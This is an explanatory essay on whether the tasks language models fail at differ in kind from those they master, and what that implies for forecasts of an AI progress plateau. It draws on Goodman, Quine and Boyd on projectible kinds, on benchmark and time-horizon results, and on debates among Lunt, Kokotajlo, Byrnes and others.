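# Do the tasks language models fail at differ in kind from the tasks they master?

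## The dispute and the background it needs

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text one small piece at a time, and for about seven years each generation has done tasks that the previous one could not. Some researchers and writers expect a plateau, meaning that improvement in a stated ability stops or slows sharply, and lastingly, while investment continues. They cite the tasks that models still fail at as evidence. Having a new scientific idea or getting better at a job over months of doing it seems to require something that writing code and solving set mathematics problems do not. If so, further progress on code and mathematics might not help models do those tasks.

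Most people who reject this argument grant that the failed tasks are different, but reply that failed tasks always are. The tasks models failed at in 2020 and 2023 also differed in some way from the tasks they could do, and later models could do many of them. They conclude that this kind of difference, which was present before every earlier gain, is no reason to think the next gain won't come.

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on who is right, because they extend a past trend. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that following straight lines on graphs leads to AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), a post for readers who work on AI safety, argued that this inference fails if models cannot reason carefully in unfamiliar situations and neither larger models nor added tools make up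 for the lack. In that case, at least one significant breakthrough would still separate current systems from AI that does research, and the trend would not show when it will come. If no such barrier exists, Aschenbrenner's forecast becomes much more plausible. The post gave a 65% chance that current designs, tools included, would improve enough to do original AI research, but acknowledged that this claim was too vague to bet on. An update later in 2024 was more optimistic, after a newer OpenAI model did much better on one of the puzzles that had prompted the doubt.

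The resulting forecasts can differ by decades. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) guessed 2050 for the first AI that does the work of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. He called the guess essentially worthless. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario that Lunt was criticising, had by then moved his central estimate from 2027 to 2028. Yet Lunt thought the scenario's projections of computing power were basically reasonable, so the two disagreed mainly about what capabilities that computing power would produce.

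Doubts like Lunt's were common among specialists at the time. The forum post *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a survey of 475 experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities). A respondent could doubt that scaling would reach AGI and still expect years of steady gains, so the result doesn't show that most expected a plateau. The survey also predates every model of 2026.

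### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The strengths of the connections between the network's units are called weights, and training adjusts them. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

The first stage is pretraining. The network receives text from a web page or a book and must predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model assigns "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program compares the prediction with the token that came next in the text and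 slightly adjusts the network's weights to make that token more probable.

The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right token. If the model gave "deserved" a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61; at 0.5 it is 0.69. Developers repeat the step over trillions of tokens. Learning some grammar or chemistry improves a network's predictions, so training favours it, although nothing in the procedure refers to either subject.

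An early form of this dispute was about how far prediction alone could take a language model. In 2022, Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that a network that predicts text well is learning a model of the world. Neither claim settles what to expect of current models, because developers now train them to do more than predict text.

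After pretraining, people compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. This turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. A further stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to turn an earlier model, V3, into R1. DeepSeek gave V3 many hard problems, and training made the model more likely to repeat approaches that led to right answers and less likely to repeat those that led to wrong ones.

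The method needs a program or a fixed rule that can check whether an answer is correct. Developers typically use mathematics problems with known answers and code with automatic tests, though Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, notes that they can extend the idea to other fields. The method rewards correct results, whereas pretraining rewards matching existing text. Raschka adds that after R1 essentially every major developer released a "reasoning" version of its model. An argument about what language models cannot do may therefore hold for one training recipe (the combination of architecture, data, and training and inference methods behind a generation of models) but not for the next.

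### How people run one

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The network takes a user's request as text and produces probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token and appends it, then the network runs again on the longer text. Every run passes through the same number of layers, 96 in the case of GPT-3, which limits how much calculation can go into any single token.

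Chain of thought is the usual way around that limit. The model writes intermediate text, which it can read as it works, before giving its answer. For example, a model that must answer 17 times 24 immediately has to find the product within a run or two. If it can first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, it then only needs to add those two numbers. Training on checkable answers reinforces this method wherever longer working leads to more correct answers.

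A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. To use a calculator or run a program, the model writes a request in a set format. The scaffold carries out the request and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. The model can also write its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, played a maze game with the ability to run code. Astra wrote a program for finding routes, then others for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen.

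Scaffolds complicate any list of things that models cannot do. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same set of games with two scaffolds, or "harnesses", using the same weights and the highest effort setting. Astra scored 62.7% with a scaffold that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Someone who had seen only the first result might have blamed the model for a failure caused largely by the scaffold. The work of getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, scaffold and budget, is called elicitation.

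### Benchmarks, saturation and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. One popular benchmark, GSM-8K, contains over eight thousand elementary-school word problems. FrontierMath contains hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate to research mathematics.

Such scores can overstate a model's ability. If test items, or close relatives of them, were in the training data, the model may be recalling answers. Mitchell's essay reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before its 2021 training cut-off and much worse on later ones. A high score can also hide how fragile a skill is. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems, for instance that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested in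 2025 did substantially worse. Those models are now old, and the finding is weak evidence about later ones, but it is still true that a score measures performance only on the items in the test, and any conclusion about other tasks is an inference.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. Scores then level off because the test has no harder questions, whatever the rate of progress outside it. This is easy to mistake for a plateau in progress itself. Saturation also doesn't show that a model has all of the ability the benchmark is named after.

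The time horizon is an attempt at a longer ruler. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and looks at how a model's success rate falls as the human working time rises. A simple curve describes the fall:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person the time t, k sets how steeply p falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t = h. A model with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon is shorter at a higher success rate. With k = 1, the same model would reach 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. These times are how long the tasks take a person, and the model itself may take minutes or many hours.

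The horizon puts short and long tasks on one scale, which makes trends easy to plot. It uses length as a proxy for difficulty, and METR's tasks come largely from software and related fields, where scoring is comparatively easy. A model's horizon could keep doubling while the model made no progress on some quite different kind of task. The two sides disagree about whether any such task exists.

### Where things stood in autumn 2026

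ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Astra's two scores differed so much, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of its paper. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and, at best, 99.9% on the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath.

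ARC Prize's staff had expected that even when AI systems learned to solve the games, they would still need many more moves than people do. But with the more generous harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declines to call the model AGI, arguing that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much messier.

### Who holds which view

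Taylor G. Lunt, a programmer who writes on Substack, predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 people would broadly acknowledge that language models were plateauing. In January 2026 he was still reporting that the models made elementary mistakes about once a day in his work. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, argued in essays up to 2025 that human-level AI would come from a different, more brain-like kind of system.

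Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime prominent critic of the field, now has a more mixed view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance but suspects that "we will see loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, also has a mixed view. The abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) states that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization", but this claim covers only one stage of training and leaves open what later stages can add. He also reviewed ARC Prize's post on Astra before publication, which describes meaningful progress towards generalization.

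On the other side, Kokotajlo expects AI to overtake human researchers within years, though he told Lunt that he and his co-authors also thought it would take longer than 2027. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay in March 2025, takes this side less firmly. He thought AGI within three years and a five-year plateau were both possible. He also believed that something fundamental would eventually get in the way of exponential growth in what models can do, though he had "no earthly idea" what. He belongs among the critics because none of the limits other people had proposed so far looked fundamental to him, at least for the next few years.

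## Being different, being different in kind, and being out of reach

Someone who says that language models will stall before they can run a research project, because research is nothing like fixing a bug, has made three claims at once:

- The tasks differ: at least one feature is true of every failed task and of no mastered task.
- They differ in kind: the failed tasks need something that the mastered tasks do not need at all, so progress on the mastered tasks need not carry over.
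- They are out of reach: a stated class of systems will plateau before it can do the failed tasks.

Tasks can differ without differing in kind. Suppose a model can add numbers of up to ten digits but fails at longer ones. The feature "more than ten digits" picks out its failures exactly. But adding long numbers takes the same step as adding short ones (add two digits, carry if necessary), only more often. Anything that makes the model more reliable at that step will help with both, so the tasks differ in degree.

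A difference in kind also doesn't put a task out of reach. Suppose a model that accepts only text fails at reading X-rays. Better handling of text will never let it take in a picture, so the task needs something new. Developers can supply it by adding a component that turns pictures into numbers the network can process. A sceptic who infers a plateau from a difference in kind must also show that nobody will supply what is missing in the period in question, and that usually takes a separate argument.

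### Why any two lists differ

Tasks on any two lists with no item in common differ in some way, even if only in which list they are on. People who claim that the tasks models fail at differ from the tasks they master usually have a more interesting feature in mind, such as length or the lack of a checkable answer. But interesting features that separate the two lists are easier to find than one might expect.

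Take five failed tasks and five mastered ones, and a yes/no feature that has nothing to do with what models can do. Each task has the feature with probability one half, independently of the others. The probability that all five failed tasks have it and all five mastered tasks lack it is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1024. That would be impressive if somebody had named the feature before seeing the tasks. If they instead looked through n such features, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

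1 − (1023/1024)^n

For n = 700 this comes to 49.5%, so a person who considers 700 irrelevant features has about an even chance of finding one that separates the lists perfectly. If they also accept a feature that the mastered tasks have and the failed ones lack, the chance rises to about 75%. If they instead keep to the original direction but allow one exception, they need only about 64 features for an even chance.

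Real features aren't coin tosses, and they overlap. Long tasks often lack checkable answers, for example, so a person who considers both features gets fewer than two independent tries. But people also tend to think up features after seeing the lists, and nobody counts the ones they discarded. The calculation therefore shows only that a perfect fit on ten tasks is weak evidence by itself, not how often proposed differences are flukes. A perfect fit on longer lists is stronger evidence. With ten tasks on each side, a person would need to look through about 727,000 features for an even chance of finding a perfect fit by luck. Statistical tests for categories can also account for the search.

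A feature that fits ten tasks by luck is as likely to be wrong as right on the eleventh. A forecaster needs some reason to expect that a feature fitting the old cases will also fit new ones. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly using emeralds and ravens as examples.

### Goodman's riddle

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman compared two inferences. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men are too. Both inferences have the same logical form, so the form can't be what makes the copper inference better. Goodman called a property projectible if observed cases of it support conclusions about unobserved cases.

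To show how deep the difficulty goes, he invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examined it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examined it before t and it is blue. Let t be the end of 2026. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and so every one of them is also grue. If evidence were only a matter of counting favourable cases, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" would have exactly the same support. Yet they disagree about emeralds that miners first dig up in 2027, which should be green on one hypothesis and blue on the other. (No emerald has to change colour for something to be grue. The definition just treats stones examined before t differently from the rest.)

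Goodman argued that "grue" is not a bad word just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. Which word looks artificial depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have projected it many times before. Critics often object that this describes which words people rely on without explaining why relying on them works.

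We could define a word like "grue" for language models by calling a task "mechanical" if some language model does it by the end of 2026, and "creative" otherwise. The statement "language models do only mechanical tasks" then fits every result so far by definition. It also implies that from 2027 on, no model will do a task that none had done before. The same statement with a cutoff at the end of 2022 would have fit every result up to then, and later models would soon have proved it wrong. Few people define their terms this openly, but a critic who redraws the boundary of "real creativity" after each new success is using the term in much the same way.

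Optimists have to solve the riddle too. Models have improved on nearly every task that has a benchmark, but the number of benchmarks doesn't show whether that record is projectible to tasks that nobody knows how to score.

### Kinds and causes

In "Natural Kinds", Quine (1969) proposed that a projectible term is one that is true of all and only the things of some kind. Green emeralds are a kind and grue emeralds aren't, because any two green emeralds resemble each other, while two grue emeralds may be different colours. Quine was uneasy with this answer because he thought the notion of similarity was scientifically dubious.

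Quine concluded that the complement of a projectible term need not be projectible. "Black" and "raven" are projectible, but "non-black" and "non-raven" are not, since non-black things include bananas and clouds and have little else in common. "Tasks that language models fail at" is a complement of this sort, and includes comforting a child, smelling whether milk has gone off and managing a laboratory for a year. Even if the mastered tasks had a great deal in common, the rest might not, and then no single explanation would cover all the failures. Quine allowed that a complement limited to a narrower class can be projectible, as "male human" and "non-male human" both are. A sceptic could likewise compare tasks within a narrow class, such as programming jobs with automatic tests and those without.

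In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) argued that some groupings support inference when others don't because they match the causal structure of the world. He took the problem from John Locke. Suppose that every sample of a substance so far has had a certain power because of its hidden structure. We have reason to expect the next sample to have that power only if we have reason to think it shares the structure. Similarly, when models have failed at every task of a certain type, they are likely to fail at the next one if whatever caused the earlier failures is present again.

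So nobody can tell whether a feature is projectible just by inspecting its definition. Boyd argued that such judgements always rest on background theories, and that scientists revise the judgements when the theories change. For language models, the relevant theory would have to explain how training and inference produce successes and failures. That theory is still very incomplete, which is one reason well-informed people can disagree about the same list of failures.

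Philosophers also disagree about whether kinds need sharp boundaries. One criterion that philosophers have suggested, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), is that there be no smooth transition from one kind to another. Chemical elements meet this criterion. Chlorine has 17 protons and argon has 18, and no atom can fall in between. Boyd's main example was biological species, in which mechanisms such as interbreeding keep a cluster of features together, though imperfectly. He argued that intermediate populations are to be expected, given how new species form, and that a definition that ruled them out would be misleading.

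This matters because people often reject a proposed difference in kind by saying that the tasks lie on a spectrum. That reply refutes the proposal on the stricter criterion, but not on Boyd's account if some mechanism keeps the two ends apart. Tasks on a spectrum can also differ in kind if the difference is defined by what a task needs. Translating a paragraph requires no memory of earlier days, taking over a colleague's work for a week requires some, and running a department requires years of it. The step from none to some is a difference in kind, while the step from a week to years is a difference in degree. So once a system has some lasting memory, what was a difference in kind becomes one of degree.

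The opposite mistake is to treat a difference of degree as a difference in kind. The philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguished differences in kind that arise when an underlying quantity passes a threshold, as when water freezes, from those that no such quantity explains. In *Mortimer Adler lectures; The difference it makes, part 2*, he applied this distinction to people and machines. He argued that a machine passing a test of conversation would be evidence that humans differ in kind only in the threshold sense.

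Tasks with many steps easily produce thresholds. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about one such proof in 38,000. At 99% it completes 37% of them, and at 99.9% about 90%. An observer who sees only finished proofs might conclude that the model had acquired a new ability, when it had only started making fewer errors.

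### Kinds for what purpose?

The main objection to relying on kinds at all is that how people should sort things depends on their purpose. John Dupré, a philosopher of biology whom Robert A. Wilson quotes, held that there is "no God-given, unique way to classify" the products of evolution, and that the best way depends partly on the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with lilies. Florists and gardeners count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, but botanists don't place either in the genus *Lilium*. Dupré thought both groupings were legitimate and tracked real similarities. Conventionalists go further and deny that botanists' categories fit nature any better than cooks' do.

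If this is right, we can't say whether research and coding "really" differ in kind until we know what the classification is for. A university has good reasons to put them in different departments, but those reasons are irrelevant to a forecast. Even so, some classifications serve a given purpose better than others. Boyd contrasted the gene with the fish fork. People can define "fish fork" more or less as they please because nobody uses the category to make discoveries, but biologists use "gene" to predict and explain, so a badly drawn category would give them wrong predictions. In this dispute, people choose to classify tasks in order to predict what future systems will be able to do, but how well a category serves that purpose isn't up to them.

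Categories that work well for people may therefore work badly for models. "Reasoning" and "creativity" are well entrenched, in Goodman's sense, because they have long helped people predict one another. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can nearly always count the letters in a word. In people these abilities come from one brain and one education, the kind of mechanism that Boyd thought held a cluster together. A language model gets its abilities from a different process. It reads tokens rather than letters, so it can have trouble counting letters for reasons unrelated to how well it handles proofs. An elementary mistake is thus much weaker evidence about a model's harder abilities than it would be about a person's, and an impressive proof is also weaker evidence about the model's other abilities.

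### What has been crossed and what has not

Whether a difference is one of kind or of degree turns out to be a poor guide to whether anyone will get past it. There are examples of all four combinations, some of them from computing in general:

| | Crossed | Not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in kind | From handling text to reading images | From telling whether a program stops within 1,000 steps to telling, for every possible program, whether it ever stops |
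| Difference in degree | From five-minute software tasks to half-hour ones | From trying every 40-bit encryption key to trying every 128-bit key |

GPT-3 accepted only text. OpenAI's GPT-4, announced in 2023, could also take images, because its developers had given it a way to receive them.

A computer can find out whether a program stops within 1,000 steps by running it. But running a program for any length of time may never reveal that it will go on for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether every program eventually stops. This barrier is permanent, but as far as anyone knows people can't get past it either, so it gives no reason to expect models to stop short of human ability. A sceptic needs a task that people can do. Candidates such as learning a job over several months would belong in the same cell of the table if models never managed them,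 but the two sides disagree about whether models ever will.

The software example comes from METR's early measurements. GPT-4 completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five minutes, and by late 2024 a version of Anthropic's Claude completed about half of those that take about half an hour. General improvements in the models helped with both, as one would expect if the tasks differ in degree, though someone could argue that they differ in kind because half-hour tasks need planning and five-minute ones don't.

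Searching for a 40-bit encryption key and searching for a 128-bit one differ only in degree, since the same short program can do both. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can get through all the 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying all the 128-bit keys would take it about 10^22 years. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more bits in the same time. If the work an ability requires grows like this, progress can stall unless someone finds a shortcut, even when the harder tasks require nothing different in kind.

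How soon it stalls depends on the computing power available. If that power quadrupled every year, the searchable length would grow by two bits a year, and going from 40 bits to 128 would take 44 years. So a sceptic who relies on exponential growth in the computing power required has to say how quickly that requirement rises with each improvement, and compare that with how quickly spending and efficiency are growing.

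### A plateau in which systems?

Anyone who predicts a plateau also needs to specify what stays fixed. The prediction might be about one model, one training recipe, or every system built on language models, and it can be true of one of these and false of another.

Whether accuracy at multiplying two twelve-digit numbers will stay below 10% depends on which systems the prediction covers. If a model gets 2% of such problems right when it has to answer immediately, with no intermediate text and no tools, it will still get about 2% under those conditions next year, because its weights are fixed. The prediction is true of that model. If the prediction also covers larger models trained with the same method, accuracy might rise or stay the same, and only experiments could settle which. If it covers every system built on language models, giving the original model a calculator makes it false right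 away, even with no change to the weights.

The prediction about one model is almost guaranteed to come true, so it is of little interest. Even that prediction needs to specify the conditions of use, because GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights. If one training recipe plateaued, developers would have a reason to switch to another, and they may already be doing so. Because they can switch, the main threat to forecasts such as Aschenbrenner's is a plateau across the widest class. But even a successful switch could take years, and a forecast of AI researchers by 2027 would then fail without such a plateau.

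The boundary of the widest class is also hard to draw. Suppose a company combines a language model with a new learning method of the brain-like sort that Byrnes expects, and the combined system learns a job over several months. An optimist could count it as a system built on a language model. A sceptic could reply that the new method learned the job and the language model only handled the conversation. Testing how much ability remained without the language model would give some evidence, but if both parts were essential, each side could still claim to have been right. Forecasters can avoid this dispute only by agreeing beforehand which additions would count as a new kind of system.

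## The argument from difference to plateau, and the reply that it proves nothing

A sceptic who has named a difference, and has said which systems the forecast covers, still needs several steps to get to a plateau. People who argue this way rarely write them all down. Let F be whatever the sceptic thinks the failed tasks need, such as original ideas or the ability to learn from months of work. The full argument is then:

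1. The tasks that models fail at need F, and the tasks they master don't.
2. Whatever is making models better doesn't improve F.
3. The tasks that matter need F.

Therefore progress on the tasks that matter will stall.

Which tasks matter depends on the forecast. For Aschenbrenner's forecast, the tasks that matter are those of an AI researcher. Lunt, who comments online as talelore, said that jobs such as AI research and fiction writing need a kind of thinking that models lack, but that transcription does not. He expected AI to transform some industries well before it could replace the best programmers. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect AI to change office work a great deal.

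Premise 3 is also easy to accept too quickly, because a machine may not need F even where people do. Strong chess players rely on a feel for which positions are promising, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. So a sceptic has to show that no available method works without F, not just that people use it.

### Why premise 2 matters most

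Most of the discussion is about premise 1, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Suppose the mastered tasks also need a little F. Progress would still stall if models had too little F for the tasks that matter and weren't gaining more. If they are gaining more, a stall doesn't follow, however deeply the two sets of tasks differ.

A model needs the ability to notice and correct its own mistakes when it works through a long proof, but not when it answers in one word. In 2023, a sceptic could truthfully have said that this ability was needed for the proofs models failed at and for mathematical research, but not for most of the tasks they had mastered. Premise 2 would soon have been false, however, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards reasoning in which the model catches its own errors.

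The usual evidence for premise 2 is that newer models still fail at the same tasks. This is weak evidence when success requires many things to go right. In the 100-step proof, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about one proof in five billion, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about one in 38,000. On a test of a few hundred proofs, both would almost certainly score zero, even though the second model makes half as many errors per step. A sceptic needs either a measurement of F itself over several generations of models or a causal explanation of why training doesn't produce it.

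A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued that a trend is no guide unless one considers what has been driving it. The reader thought that pretraining had stopped producing gains, and that longer reasoning, better scaffolds and more reinforcement learning had kept progress going, but that most of the evidence suggested these were levelling off too. The reader expected a plateau by the end of 2025 unless another breakthrough in architecture came into use at scale. Asking what causes the gains is the right approach, but models kept improving in 2026. Companies publish little about how they build their best models, so an outsider can't easily tell whether they had adopted such a breakthrough.

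Exceptions like this one are common because premise 2 is about the present while the conclusion is about the future, and developers can change their methods. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, argues that they would do so quickly if they had to. Companies have little reason to risk a new approach while the old one still turns computing power into results. If it stopped doing so, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already had, and then progress would resume where it had stopped.

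That forecast assumes one of the alternatives supplies what is missing. If F needs an idea that nobody has had yet, trying every existing proposal won't help, and the delay could be much longer than a few months. But the sceptic has to argue separately that F needs such an idea.

### The exchange under Lunt's post

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt distinguished "shallow" thinking, which is recall and step-by-step processing, from "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. He argued that all the recent gains had been in shallow thinking and that the architecture of language models makes them bad at deep thinking.

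In August 2025, a commenter on Lunt's post objected that METR's time horizons had been growing faster and faster, so a case for an imminent plateau had to be more convincing than the record since GPT-2 in 2019. Sceptics had made the same kind of argument throughout those years, the commenter wrote, and later models had disproved it each time. Lunt would therefore have to show that the new difference was meaningfully unlike the ones models had already overcome.

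The commenter's objection also covers arguments about architecture. On this view, even a sound proof of a limit tends to show only that a language model can't do a task by a particular method. For example, a proof about what a network can multiply in a single run doesn't show what it can do with written working or a calculator.

Lunt answered that the benchmarks measure shallow thinking, so the trend in them is irrelevant to his claim. He denied picking out whatever models happened to be bad at that year, since they had always been bad at deep thinking and had made no significant progress on it. He couldn't prove this because he knew of no way to measure deep thinking except personal judgement, but he thought that, for the same reason, nobody could claim to have proved him wrong.

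If he is right about the facts, this does meet the commenter's demand. Earlier gaps narrowed as models improved. If models had made no progress on deep thinking from 2019 to 2025 while improving at almost everything else, that gap would differ from the earlier ones in a way that bears directly on premise 2. But he offers little evidence beyond his own experience as a programmer. His examples of benchmark tasks, completing a single word of code and doing arithmetic, are also only the easy ones. METR's tasks include software jobs that take a skilled person hours.

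Keeping to one category guards against redefining "creativity" after each success, but only if the category itself doesn't shift. Lunt wrote in the post that Math Olympiad problems involve deep thinking only for someone who hasn't seen millions of broadly similar problems. By that rule, a type of problem can stop needing deep thinking because developers add more examples of it to the training data. A sceptic could then attribute any success to familiarity, which would make it very hard to refute the claim that models had made no progress on deep thinking. To avoid this, a sceptic has to classify tasks before models succeed at them. Lunt partly did so by predicting that AI still wouldn't produce great business ideas or important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027. But he added "except by accident", and nobody has said how to tell an accidental breakthrough from a deliberate one.

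### A likelihood ratio of 1

Bayes' rule gives an exact version of the commenter's point about differences. Let W be the hypothesis that a plateau is coming in some stated period, N the hypothesis that none is, and D the discovery of some difference between failed and mastered tasks. Then

P(W | D) / P(N | D) = [P(W) / P(N)] × [P(D | W) / P(D | N)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the discovery is if a plateau is coming with how probable it is if none is. As long as models fail at some tasks and master others, anyone who looks for a difference will find one, whether or not a plateau is coming. Both probabilities are about 1, so their ratio is too. Someone who thought a plateau 20% likely before learning that the failed tasks are different should still think it 20% likely afterwards.

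A ratio of 1 doesn't make continued progress more likely either. Refuting the argument from difference only returns everyone to the probability they started with, though people sometimes talk as if it showed that models will keep improving. The commenter's confidence came from METR's trend, which is a separate argument.

The ratio of 1 also applies only to the fact that some difference exists. Suppose a sceptic named F in 2022 and built a test for it, and scores on that test have hardly moved over three generations of models while scores on other tests have risen. If this result would have an 80% chance of occurring with a plateau coming and a 20% chance without one, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a 20% probability of a plateau rises to 50%. These figures are invented, but any evidence for a plateau has to be something we would be less likely to see if no plateau were coming.

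The commenter's demand for a new sort of difference has the same problem, but with gaps instead of tasks. Today's gap between failed and mastered tasks is bound to differ from all the earlier gaps in some way, if only because it involves different tasks. Suppose models have crossed five gaps, and somebody looks for a feature that the sixth has and the first five lacked. A random yes/no feature has a (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64, chance of fitting this description, so a person who checks about 44 irrelevant features has an even chance of finding one that fits.

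So the standard is too easy to meet unless the new feature is related to why the earlier gaps closed. If they had all closed because developers found a way to score answers automatically, and nobody could do that for the tasks models fail at today, the difference would be relevant. The greater prestige of today's failed tasks would be relevant only if prestige affected training.

### Kokotajlo's questions

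Kokotajlo had asked for something more specific in December 2024, in an online discussion of the arguments that AGI is close. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked with him, had proposed starting with a benchmark of AI research engineering tasks and extending the trend to estimate when models will saturate it. The next step is to list the gaps between the benchmark and the real job, and estimate how long each will take to close. The gaps he listed included longer projects, slower feedback, larger codebases, and cost and speed. Byrnes replied that AGI might require new concepts, which the benchmark tasks don't require anyone to develop.

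Kokotajlo accepted this as one more possible gap but doubted that the distinction between old and new concepts would last. It reminded him of older debates about whether language models truly understand anything. When another participant objected that a resemblance isn't an argument, he replied that the burden of proof was on anyone who thought the distinction mattered. He wrote that experts had repeatedly said language models could never do some particular thing, and that the models were doing it a year or two later.

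He then asked whether the distinction was binary or a matter of degree. If it was a matter of degree, how could anyone measure models' progress, and had they really made none in recent years? If they had made none, could something other than the need for a new kind of AI explain that? He gave the ARC puzzles as an example of a test where models had made no significant progress until 2024.

These are good questions to ask about any proposed difference. The first is about premise 1 and the others are about premise 2. The answer to the last may be, for example, that developers hadn't tried to improve the ability, that they had no suitable training data, or that the test gave no credit for partial progress, as with the 100-step proofs. In each case the lack of progress could end without a new kind of AI.

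Elsewhere in the discussion, Byrnes conceded that he had described a spectrum, from routine work to insight, as binary. As with memory in the previous section, a difference of degree can still matter. But if insight comes in degrees, it isn't enough for Byrnes to show that today's models have little of it. He would also have to show that the amount isn't growing, or is growing too slowly to matter within the period of the forecast.

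Two other participants didn't accept that the burden was on the sceptics. One thought Kokotajlo was in effect treating all abilities as a single quantity and expecting it to keep rising. The participant argued that this approach would have badly misled anyone who used it when search engines appeared. A computer could suddenly produce a poem as good as Billy Collins's after a few keystrokes, which looks like an enormous advance in machine poetry if you ignore that a person wrote the poem. To see why it isn't one, you have to ask how the computer produced the poem, and that requires distinguishing between abilities.

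The same participant conceded that lumping works for economic trends, but said those trends don't predict a transformation within two years. A date that early can only come from a belief about what is driving AI progress, so it needs its own defence. Rejecting that date doesn't commit anyone to a plateau. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a post the participant linked to, argues that AGI probably won't come very soon, but recommends preparing for it to arrive within 10 years as well as in 20 or 50.

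The participant who had first objected to Kokotajlo's comparison also argued that models' successes at things experts said they couldn't do fit several forecasts: that current methods will lead to AGI within two or three years, that AGI will take twenty years, or that several more surprises will be followed by a plateau. If the past successes are about equally probable on each of these forecasts, their likelihood ratio is also close to 1, and they give us almost no reason to prefer one forecast to another.

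Kokotajlo denied that he was lumping all abilities together. He wrote that he had a more detailed picture of them but hadn't been given a reason to adopt the sceptics' categories. He also complained that his questions about measurement were still unanswered. Both complaints seem fair to me. The search-engine example shows that some distinctions between abilities matter, but it doesn't show that the distinction between old and new concepts is one of them.

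### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The worry about counting all progress as progress towards one goal is older than language models. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, objected to defining progress as any movement towards the ultimate goal. He wrote that by that definition, the first person to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

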